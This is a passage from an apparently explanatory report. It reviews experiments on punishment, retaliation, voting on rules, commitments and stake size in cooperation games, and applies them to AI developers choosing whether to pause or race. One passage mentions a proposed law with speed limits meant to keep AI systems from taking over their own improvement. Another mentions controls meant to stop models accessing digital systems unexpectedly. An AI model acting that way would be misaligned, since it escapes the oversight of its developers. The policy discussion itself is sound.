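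Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. If everyone is selfish, the threat of punishment is not credible. Punishing costs the punisher money, so nobody will do it in the last round, and backward induction implies that nobody will punish in earlier rounds either.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
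| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the students in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. When students played without punishment first, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had used it.

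Students punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell below the average. In fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points. Low contributors in fixed groups gave more in the round after they were punished 89 percent of the time. Students also punished low contributors in reshuffled groups, where any improvement would mostly benefit other people. Fehr and Gächter suggest that people who cooperate strongly dislike being the "sucker" and will give up money to punish whoever took advantage of them.

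### When free riding stops paying

Many later experiments use a simpler rule, in which each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 they would have earned by also contributing 20. The other three must spend more than 4 tokens between them to make free riding less profitable than contributing. If each spends 2, the free rider loses 18 and is left with 26.

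This punishment costs the group 24 tokens in that round, 6 from the punishers and 18 from the free rider. If the free rider then contributes everything, the group earns 12 more tokens per round and recovers the cost in two rounds. Each punisher has spent 2 tokens and earns 8 more in every later round. But each would earn more if the other two paid for the punishment, so players can free ride on punishing as well as on contributing.

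Whether punishment deters free riding depends on how much each token spent on it takes from the free rider. If 1 token removed only 1, the three contributors would together need to spend more than 12 to make free riding unprofitable. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Goods Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) varied how much damage a given amount of punishment did, and found that contributions rose as the damage increased. Below a certain level of damage, cooperation declined as it does without punishment, and groups could end up worse off than if they had been unable to punish.

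The table compares punishing the free rider with the only response available in the basic game, which is to stop contributing:

| Response to one free rider | Free rider earns | The other three earn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 24 each |
| Each contributor spends 2 on punishment | 26 | 22 each |
| One contributor stops contributing | 36 | 36 for that player, 16 for each of the other two |
| All three stop contributing | 20 | 20 each |

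When one contributor stops, the free rider and the two remaining contributors each lose 8 tokens, so two thirds of the damage falls on cooperators. The player who stops gains 12 tokens, so the others can't tell whether the motive is protest against the free rider or selfishness. Either way, they have less reason to continue. If all three stop, the free rider no longer benefits from their contributions, but cooperation has ended.

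### Whether the group ends up richer

Punishment is expensive at the start, when players still need to show that they will use it. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, it reduced average earnings for the first three rounds and increased them from the fourth round onwards. By the last round, groups earned about 20 percent more than without punishment. In reshuffled groups, earnings were higher only in the last two rounds. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) notes that groups in such experiments often earned less overall when they could punish.

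Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that these experiments were too short for the benefits of punishment to appear, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on their study. They kept the same groups together for 50 rounds. Players who could punish earned much more than those who couldn't, partly because they rarely needed to punish, as Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. Gächter said free riders knew there were punishers in the group, so the threat was enough to deter them. The threat stopped working at the end, when players tried to get away with free riding or punished others with impunity, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*.

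Playing more rounds does not guarantee that punishment will raise earnings. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and Rand (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying 14 features. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. How much a longer game helped depended on whether the group could communicate. The researchers' statistical models predicted the results of new experiments better than experts did, so confident predictions about a new setting deserve some suspicion.

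### Punishing people who contribute

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game in 16 cities with 1,120 students. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and 1 token of punishment removed 3. These are the average contributions in six of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
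|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment led to an at least weakly significant rise in contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed only a little in how harshly students punished free riders, but far more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. In some cities, students punished such people as harshly as they punished free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

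Revenge is the most likely reason for antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors. In most of the cities, students who had just been punished spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round. Some players may also have punished others because they expected to be punished themselves. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) let players punish in several stages and found no antisocial punishment in the first stage. They infer that antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments, which have only one stage, mostly comes from players who expect to be punished and retaliate in advance. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, such as wanting to earn more than everyone else, or resenting people whose generosity makes others look bad.

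Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. A comparison of sixteen groups of students can't show that weak courts cause antisocial punishment, because the countries differ in many other ways. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that informal punishment can easily replace missing formal enforcement.

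### When the target can hit back

Fehr and Gächter made retaliation difficult by hiding who had punished whom. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. In a later experiment, *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. In an early version of Nikiforakis's study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), more than half of the retaliators in reshuffled groups gave back exactly as many punishment points as they had received.

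Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, varied whether players could retaliate against those who punished them and whether they could punish others for how they had used punishment. Some participants used an extra stage of punishment to penalise people who had let free riders off, so retaliation was not always misdirected. Cooperation was still lower overall than when nobody could respond to punishment.

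Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested whether the long-run benefit survives retaliation. They had 120 students in Melbourne play 30 rounds in fixed groups. Some groups could not punish. Others could punish once per round, under changing identification numbers that prevented grudges. In the remaining groups, everyone kept the same number throughout, and players could go on punishing one another within a round until they stopped or ran out of money. The table covers the second half of the game:

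| Rounds 16 to 30 | No punishment | Punishment without retaliation | Punishment with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Average earnings | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

Groups that could punish contributed similar amounts whether or not players could retaliate. Before punishment was deducted, players earned 28.9 tokens per round in groups without retaliation and 27.5 in groups with it. Punishment reduced earnings by about 1.2 tokens, to 27.7, in the groups without retaliation and by about 3.2, to 24.3, in the groups with it. The second loss was larger because some players carried on feuds. Only the groups without retaliation earned significantly more than groups that couldn't punish. However, with ten groups of each kind, the difference in earnings between groups with and without retaliation could be due to chance.

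Explaining a punishment may reduce the harm it does. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* describes an experiment in which 192 students in Valencia could punish each other and retaliate over ten rounds. Some could send a message with a punishment, explaining how much people should contribute and why. Others had to write something to anyone they retaliated against. Groups with either kind of message contributed and earned more than groups with neither, although they did not punish significantly less.

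Discussing the decision with teammates did not prevent retaliation. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) compared individuals with teams of three who chatted before each choice. Allowing punishment and retaliation did not significantly raise contributions by individuals or teams. Punishing free riders drew about as much retaliation as punishing contributors. The teams' conversations showed that they retaliated out of emotion, which suggests that discussion did not make them much more calculating.

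### Penalties for a developer that races

In the game where benefits add up, a developer that races while three others pause gets 9 instead of 7, so a penalty of more than 2 would remove its gain. If one of the others responds by racing too, it gains 2, while the first racer and the two developers still pausing each lose 3. In the version where everyone must pause, responding this way doesn't reduce the first racer's payoff any further, because a single racer has already destroyed the benefit.

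The developers' policies mostly provide for this blunt response. OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's condition about a significant lead let either company respond to a rival's racing by doing less to limit risks itself, but neither provision takes anything directly from the rival. Bringing forward a model release or restarting a training run has the same problem. A developer would probably describe any of these as keeping up, and outsiders could not tell whether it was punishing the racer or had wanted to resume anyway.

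Developers have some narrower ways to punish a developer that breaks its promise to pause, such as publicising the breach and trying to hire away its staff. Public criticism may matter, since Chaudhuri lists expressions of disapproval among the things that help conditional cooperators keep contributing. Developers could also stop sharing safety information with the developer that broke its promise, but if that made its models more dangerous, everyone would suffer. Jointly refusing to do business with it would risk violating antitrust law.

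People outside the group of developers can impose stronger penalties. A chip supplier or cloud provider could refuse to serve the racer, and losing computing power would probably hurt the racer far more than losing one customer would hurt the supplier. Researchers could resign, which would slow the company and might strengthen its more careful rivals. Customers could switch, but by then the racer's product may be the best one. Investors could sell their shares, but if they expect racing to be profitable, they are more likely to buy. Regulators can already restrict one company's models without restricting anyone else's, as US export controls did to Anthropic, though not for breaking a pause.

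It is uncertain whether these outsiders would use such penalties. Most of the experiments above let only group members punish, but *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* describes a 2014 study by Balafoutas and colleagues in which an outsider could punish someone who had taken another person's money. Outsiders punished much less when the taker could retaliate. A supplier that depends on a developer's orders may hesitate for the same reason. A regulator has less reason to fear retaliation, but it needs legal authority, and it needs reliable information to avoid penalizing developers that kept their word.

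Outsiders may also punish the wrong companies. The consumers who brought the antitrust suit did not sue Meta, whose chief executive had not endorsed a slowdown. The suit would penalize companies that had endorsed restraint, so its effect resembles antisocial punishment, although the consumers are not seeking revenge.

The size and timing of a penalty matter as much as its target. In the earlier example, the developer that expects to win a lasting lead gains 22 from racing in that round instead of 2, so the penalty has to be eleven times as large to deter it. A fine imposed a year later may come after the lead is secure. Cutting off the chips for the training run would work sooner, if someone with the power to do so knew that the run had begun.

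## Letting participants choose their own sanctions and commitments

In the punishment experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether players could punish one another. Other experiments let the players decide. In some, each player can move between groups with different rules. In others, a group votes on one rule that applies to everyone, including those who voted against it.

*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of such choices. Almost every rule designed to encourage cooperation did so once it was in force, but many players rejected these rules at first.

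### Moving to a group that punishes

The best-known experiment on moving between groups is by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (*Science*, 2006). Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12. In each round, everyone chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then played a public goods game with whoever had made the same choice. After the game, everyone got 20 more tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, while a token spent on punishment took away three.

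| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 64% | 37% |
| Share of players, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 96% | 16% |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Each member earns 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody spends on sanctions. The group with sanctions nearly reached that maximum because its members punished mostly in the early rounds.

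Players probably moved because they could see after each round how both groups were doing. In a later experiment, Gürerk told some participants how earlier players had fared. In the first round, 54 percent of the participants who were told chose the group with punishment, compared with 31 percent of those who were not.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 participants at laboratories in seven European countries. By the last round, the share of players in the group with sanctions ranged from 64 percent in Oxford to 97 percent in Zurich. That group's members earned more on average at all seven laboratories, but their advantage was only 1.3 tokens in Oxford, compared with 8.9 in Zurich, and was not statistically significant in Oxford or Warsaw.

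Fewer players choose sanctions when they can't tell who deserves them. Dannenberg and Gallier describe an experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues in which the contribution figures shown to players were sometimes wrong. More than 80 percent of players ended up in groups with punishment when the figures were always or almost always right, compared with a little over 60 percent when they were wrong half the time.

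Players also care about who punishes. Fehr and Williams (2017) let players choose among four sets of rules, and almost everyone soon chose one of two. Under both, players first said how much people should contribute and were told the average answer. All members could then punish under one set of rules, while under the other they elected someone to do it. Hardly anyone chose punishment without that first step. Fehr also reports that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions.

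In all these experiments, players who stayed in the group without sanctions did not benefit from the other group's contributions. A developer that refuses to join a pause still benefits if the pause makes AI safer, so it has less reason to join than these players had.

### Voting on one rule for everyone

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010) had groups of four choose between the ordinary game, a game with punishment and a game with rewards. Members voted until they all agreed, and their choice applied for ten rounds. When punishments and rewards were expensive relative to their effect, 62 percent of groups chose the ordinary game and only 13 percent chose punishment. Yet the groups with punishment contributed 81 percent of their tokens, compared with 27 percent in the ordinary game, and earned the most. When punishments and rewards were cheap, 85 percent of groups chose rewards and none chose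 punishment.

These groups could not change their minds after seeing the results. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups vote more than once. Depending on the version, 14 to 25 percent chose peer punishment over the ordinary game in the first vote, and 50 to 67 percent did so in the second. Groups could also vote on automatic fines. When the fine was large enough to deter free riding and cheap to set up, 71 percent adopted it in the first vote and 86 percent in the second. When the same kind of fine was expensive to set up, only 17 percent adopted it in the first vote and 33 percent in the second. The expensive fine raised contributions, but its cost used up the gain.

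Dannenberg and Gallier find that, across the studies, between a third and two thirds of individuals or groups typically adopt a rule in the first vote, and the share often rises above 80 percent when they can vote again. Fixed costs slow adoption even when the rule would pay for itself. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. When this was free, half the groups did so in the first round and all did from the second round onwards. When it had a fixed cost, none did so at first and only half ever did.

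### Does it matter who chose the rule?

People often cooperate more under a rule that they chose than under the same rule imposed by the experimenter. The table shows rates of cooperation or average contributions from five of the studies that Dannenberg and Gallier review:

| Rule | Chosen by players | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine that creates an assurance game (Dal Bó and colleagues, 2010) | 72% | 50% |
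| Peer punishment (Gürerk and colleagues, 2014) | 91% | 54% |
| Fine too small to deter (Feld and Tyran, 2002) | 71% | 38% |
| Fine too small to deter, China (Vollan and colleagues, 2017) | 59% | 60% |
| Fine large enough to deter (Tyran and Feld, 2006) | 96% | 93% |

The difference may arise because the groups that choose a rule contain more cooperative people. Suppose 60 percent of those who vote for a fine would cooperate under it, and 40 percent of those who vote against it would. If half of people vote for the fine, 50 percent will cooperate when it is imposed on everyone. In groups where three of the four members voted for it, 55 percent will cooperate on average, even if voting has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

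Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman designed their 2010 experiment to separate these explanations. A random draw decided whether a group's vote counted or the computer chose the rule, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way but got the fine either from the vote or from the computer. They concluded that choosing the fine democratically increased cooperation beyond the effect of the fine itself. People may have cooperated more because they'd had a say, or because the result told them that most of the group wanted to cooperate.

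Voting can also reduce cooperation, because groups that reject a rule often cooperate less than groups that never had the option. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, players contributed 15 percent after rejecting the deterrent fine and 30 percent when they had no choice. Across all groups, including both those that adopt a rule and those that reject it, letting people choose usually makes little difference to cooperation or reduces it. Dannenberg and Gallier therefore do not conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing a rule.

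### When outsiders still benefit

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports the experiment closest to a pause among some developers. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points per round. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and voted on whether to form the organisation. It formed only if they all agreed, and its members shared a cost of 2 points. Non-members could contribute any amount.

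In one version, each point contributed returned 0.4 to every player. If outsiders contribute nothing, the earnings are:

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Two | 15 | 36 |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 |
| Four | 31.5 | – |

Three selfish players should form the organisation without the fourth, because each earns 3.3 more than with no organisation. But when exactly three players were willing, they formed it only 23 percent of the time. When all four were willing, they formed it 69 percent of the time overall and 94 percent in the last five rounds.

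In another version, each point returned 0.65, so even two members gained by forming an organisation. Organisations of two or three still formed less than 40 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when all four players were willing.

Kosfeld and colleagues think people refuse to form an organisation that leaves someone out because they consider it unfair for outsiders to benefit. Refusing could also be a bargaining tactic, since the same four players stayed together across rounds. A refusal leaves each of the three willing players 3.3 points worse off, but if it leads the fourth to join in the next round, each then earns 8.2 points more than in an organisation of three.

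Despite these refusals, the option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points when the return was 0.4. When the return was 0.65, contributions were already high without it, and the increase from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant.

Experience does not seem to solve this problem. Across studies of organisations that bind only their members, Dannenberg and Gallier find that the share of players who joined was 51 percent at the first opportunity and 49 percent at the last. More people join when the organisation can't start without everyone. In an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues with groups of ten, 98 percent initially joined when all ten had to take part, compared with 73 percent when six were enough.

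### One common commitment or separate pledges

A group that agrees to cooperate must still decide how much each member will contribute. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating those contributions. Their groups had four members with different endowments and different benefits from the public good, and anyone could stay out of the talks.

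With separate pledges, each participant decided only what they would contribute. With a tailored agreement, participants had to agree unanimously on how much each would contribute. With a common commitment, each proposed a minimum for everyone who took part, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them, so nobody had to contribute more than they had proposed.

The usual game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 shows why a common commitment can work even with selfish people. Raising your own pledge by one token costs you 0.6. But if four players each propose a common minimum and yours is the lowest, raising it by one token makes all four contribute one more, as long as the others proposed at least that much. You then pay 1 and get back 1.6. If yours is not the lowest, raising it costs you nothing because the minimum stays the same. With three participants you gain 0.2 per token, but with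 only two you lose 0.2.

The results below are percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group:

| | Separate pledges | Tailored agreement | Common commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, when promises were binding | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Contributed, when promises were binding | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Promised, when promises were not binding | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Contributed, when promises were not binding | 34% | 34% | 52% |

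At least 82 percent of people took part in the talks under every design, so the common commitment did not succeed by attracting more participants. Tailored agreements did badly mainly because, even when promises were binding, 57 percent of the negotiations ended without an agreement. When all four members had the same endowments and benefits, tailored agreements did as well as common commitments, presumably because equal contributions were an obvious solution.

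The lowest proposal can also hold everyone back. Dannenberg and Gallier describe another experiment, with groups of ten, in which the lowest proposal again became the minimum for all. That minimum rose towards the best level in 60 percent of groups but stayed low in the other 40 percent. Schmidt and Ockenfels see the same danger in climate talks among 192 countries and suggest starting with a small club of major economies.

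### Who is bound by the accord, and who would be bound by a law

The voluntary White House accord covers only its six signatories, each of which appoints its own auditor and sets up its own controls. CNA reports that the controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. If one company adopts stricter controls, the others don't have to follow, so the accord is more like a set of separate pledges than a shared commitment.

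A law could bind developers that would never sign an accord, and the government could enforce it. Amodei has outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also govern the pace of progress at the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely. Asking for such a law is weaker evidence of willingness to slow down than a vote in a laboratory experiment, because the developer gives up nothing unless Congress acts. Anthropic's voluntary steps are somewhat better evidence. Amodei presents them as a start on following the framework, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

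Developers' support for a law might matter less than its penalties. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, people complied almost as well when a deterrent fine was imposed on them as when they had chosen it. Support would matter more for an arrangement with weak penalties or none, such as the accord.

An American law would still not cover Chinese developers unless it also restricted what they could buy or sell. In the game where benefits add up, three developers that bind themselves to pause get 4 each, while a fourth that races gets 9. The three would get 0 if everyone raced, so they gain by pausing, but the laboratory evidence suggests that they might still refuse to bind themselves. If a single racer can cause the whole disaster, the three get −5 each and are right to refuse. Anthropic gave a similar reason in June, when it argued that letting less cautious developers catch up could leave everyone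 less safe.

Developers could make a common commitment on how long to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Suppose four companies propose waits of 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, and the shortest applies to all. If the company that proposed 14 days raised its proposal to 30, every rival would also have to wait 16 days longer. Its rivals would not have to change anything if it only extended a voluntary wait of its own. But a company that wants no wait could block the agreement by proposing zero, so a law might have to set the minimum.

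It also matters which commitments the law enforces. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, making promises binding raised contributions by 31 percentage points with a common commitment but only 11 with separate pledges, partly because people pledged less when they knew they would have to deliver. If a law made each developer's own safety policy binding, developers might promise less in those policies, but they could not lower a common minimum set by law in this way.

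## Whether cooperation survives very high stakes

"High stakes" can mean that every payoff is larger, that a lone defector gains more, or that a failure to cooperate brings disaster on everyone, including those who defected. The table shows each change applied to the game in which benefits add up and four developers decide whether to pause. In the third column, the only developer to race also gains a lasting lead worth 20. In the fourth, every developer loses 6 in a disaster if anyone races.

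| | Original game | All payoffs × 1,000 | Lasting lead for a lone racer | Disaster if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pause | 7 each | 7,000 each | 7 each | 7 each |
| Three pause, one races | racer 9, others 4 | racer 9,000, others 4,000 | racer 29, others 4 | racer 3, others −2 |
| All four race | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | −6 each |
| Gain from racing if the others pause | 2 | 2,000 | 22 | −4 |

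After the first two changes, a selfish developer's best choice is still to race. The disaster turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which the developer's best choice is to pause if it expects the others to.

### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying all payoffs by the same number should not affect people who weigh their own money against other people's, because both grow in proportion. It could affect people who have a motive that doesn't grow with the money. In the promise game described earlier, B cooperates if 10γτ + *k* is more than 4, where γτ reflects guilt about each dollar of disappointment and *k* is a dislike of breaking one's word. If every payoff is 1,000 times as large, the condition becomes 10,000γτ + *k* > 4,000. The guilt term has grown as much as the temptation, but *k* may not have. If *k* stays at 5, someone who feels no guilt would keep a promise that costs $4 but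 break one that costs $4,000.

In laboratory experiments, larger sums have had little effect on cooperation. *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2008) reports that raising the stakes in a public goods game did not significantly change contributions or punishment. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites online experiments by Amir and colleagues (2012) as further evidence that higher stakes make little difference.

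Studies of sharing and trust are slightly less reassuring. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined many experiments in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with another. The ultimatum game is the same except that the other person can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers and slightly reduced what people gave in the dictator game. Neither game is a social dilemma, so this evidence is indirect. *Does stake size matter in trust games* reports an experiment in rural Bangladesh, where researchers can offer sums that are large relative to local incomes. People entrusted a significantly smaller share of their money to a partner as the stakes rose. Even with very large stakes, most people sent a substantial fraction, and most partners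 returned a substantial fraction of what they received.

Contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* played for much larger sums. The two finalists each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists, who played for jackpots averaging over $20,000. About 53 percent chose to split. The rate fell as jackpots grew, then levelled off at a little under half for the largest.

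Van den Assem and colleagues were more surprised by the high rate of cooperation at modest sums than by the decline as stakes rose. They attribute the high rate to what they call "big peanuts". A jackpot of several hundred dollars would normally matter to most people, but it looks tiny on a show where others play for tens of thousands. If this is right, people judge stakes against other sums they have in mind, and the same amount could seem large in a laboratory and small on television.

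These finalists may not be typical, because they applied to appear, producers chose them, and they survived earlier rounds in which contestants voted one another off. This selection matters because men cooperated less than women overall, but older men cooperated more than older women. The jackpot's size was not random, since it depended partly on how the contestants had played. Finalists also talked face to face before choosing, and they knew that friends, employers and strangers would watch. A bad reputation probably does about the same harm whether someone steals $500 or $50,000, so it should restrain people less as the jackpot grows.

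The finalists did not behave like standard conditional cooperators. Van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that finalists were more likely to split when they had reason to expect the other to split, although how the two had treated each other earlier in the show did matter. The payoffs may explain part of this. If the chance that the other finalist splits is *p* and the jackpot is *J*, stealing earns *pJ* on average and splitting earns *pJ*/2, so greater trust in the other finalist also makes stealing more profitable. A finalist who expects the other to steal has nothing to gain by stealing too, because either choice would then earn nothing.

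### Raising only the gain from defecting

In a prisoner's dilemma, let *T* be what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, *R* what each earns if both cooperate, *P* what each earns if both defect, and *S* what a lone cooperator earns. Three ratios describe the incentives:

- Temptation is (*T* − *R*)/*T*, the gain from defecting against a cooperator.
- Risk is (*P* − *S*)/*P*, the loss from cooperating with a defector.
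- Efficiency is (*R* − *P*)/*R*, the gain from cooperating together instead of defecting together.

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number leaves these ratios unchanged. They therefore separate the second kind of change from the first.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk best explained how much cooperation varied across games that people played once, while temptation best explained the variation across games with a fixed number of rounds. In an article for the LSE, Mengel argues that people often fail to cooperate because they fear being exploited, not because they are greedy. *Golden Balls* fits this argument, since the temptation to steal is high but splitting carries almost no risk.

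The finding about risk looks weaker in a reanalysis by Gächter and colleagues. Of Mengel's 73 one-shot games, they kept only the 36 that were strict prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation produced the highest total earnings. The estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of temptation was not significant either, but the estimate was large and very imprecise. The reanalysis can't show whether risk or temptation matters more, because it covers only 36 games, from experiments that also differed in other ways.

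Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, changing one ratio at a time across eight games. *R* was always 500. *T* was 600 or 800, *P* was 200 or 400, and *S* varied. Some participants played all eight games without learning the results in between, while about 1,600 others played just one. The table averages the rates of cooperation over the four games with each payoff:

| Payoff | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
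|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting against a cooperator earns 600 | 41% | 54% | 56% |
| Defecting against a cooperator earns 800 | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| Mutual defection earns 200 | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| Mutual defection earns 400 | 32% | 46% | 52% |

A higher temptation reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points among people who saw several games, but had no detectable effect on those who saw only one. People may need something to compare a payoff with before they respond to it, which would fit the "big peanuts" explanation. Inattention is another possible explanation, because most participants who played one game seemed to expect their partner to choose whichever option was labeled A, regardless of the payoffs.

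People in all three groups cooperated more when mutual defection paid less, which increased the benefit of mutual cooperation. They did so even though a selfish player should defect in every one of these games. Risk had no significant effect in any group.

Participants in the eight-game experiment also thought their partner was less likely to cooperate when defecting paid more. Gächter and colleagues estimate that this pessimism accounted for 21 percent of the effect of temptation among students and 15 percent among online workers, although the method relies on strong assumptions. A large reward for defecting can therefore discourage cooperation even from a player who doesn't want the reward but thinks others do.

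### When a conditional cooperator stops reciprocating

People may cooperate less because they expect less of others or because they have become less willing to reciprocate. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) separated these explanations by using the same eight games but letting one player move first. Participants stated how they would respond to each choice by the first mover, so they did not have to guess what that player would do. The researchers ran the experiment with 106 online workers and later repeated it with 143 students from the University of Nottingham.

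The share who cooperated only if the first mover did ranged from 27 to 48 percent, depending on the payoffs. When the gain from defecting rose from 100 to 300, this share fell on average from 43 to 34 percent among online workers and from 42 to 33 percent among students. It rose by 6 to 7 percentage points when defecting hurt the first mover more. The differences went in the same direction in every comparison, though many were not statistically significant on their own.

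More than 70 percent of both the online workers and the students switched strategies at least once across the eight games. Among the online workers, 13 percent were conditional cooperators in every game and another 13 percent were always free riders. Among the students, 10 percent were always conditional cooperators and 19 percent were always free riders.

This is what one would expect if people care about others' earnings, but only up to a point. Let ρ be the weight a second mover puts on the first mover's earnings, with the remaining 1 − ρ on their own. If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover does better by cooperating when

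*R* > (1 − ρ)*T* + ρ*S*, which is the same as ρ > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*).

With *R* at 500 and *S* at 90, the required ρ is about 0.20 when *T* is 600 and 0.42 when *T* is 800. Someone with a ρ of 0.3 reciprocates when *T* is 600 and defects when it is 800, although their preferences haven't changed. If all four payoffs were 1,000 times as large, the required values would stay the same.

Some of the switching may instead have come from mistakes, since selfish people who sometimes err would also defect more reliably when defecting pays more. To separate the two explanations, Baader and colleagues had 97 students each respond to cooperation in 64 games. Of these students, 12 percent always chose what earned them most, and 6 percent always cooperated. The choices of 66 percent implied that they gave significantly positive weight to the other player's earnings. In the published version, Baader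 and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation results from how such preferences interact with the payoffs, rather than being a fixed trait.

Thöni and Volk's review found a similar share of conditional cooperators across public goods experiments with different returns and group sizes. This seems to suggest that conditional cooperation doesn't depend much on payoffs, but under the review's definition, someone could contribute much less when the return fell and still count as a conditional cooperator. In a game where players must either cooperate fully or defect, the same person might switch to defecting when the return fell.

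### A disaster that everyone shares

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied the third kind of change in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account and could not get this money back. If the group collected at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player faced a fixed chance of losing it all.

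Giving half of one's money, or €20, was an equal share of the target. The table compares what each player could expect if everyone did so and if nobody gave anything:

| Chance of loss if the group missed the target | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Expected earnings if everyone gives €20 | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| Expected earnings if nobody gives | €4 | €20 | €36 |

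The groups facing a 10 percent risk failed because players did better on average by taking the risk. At 50 percent, contributing and taking the risk were worth the same on average. Only the groups facing a 90 percent risk had a strong joint interest in reaching the target, and half of those still failed, most by a small amount. Each player wanted the group to succeed but preferred the others to pay for it. A player who gave €20 in a group that fell just short had a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

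In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether players cooperate to prevent a catastrophe when they don't know how much they must contribute. Groups of ten could contribute up to 200 units in total. When everyone knew that 150 units would prevent the catastrophe, most groups avoided it. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed, even though players could announce pledges before contributing. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost reduced cooperation far less.

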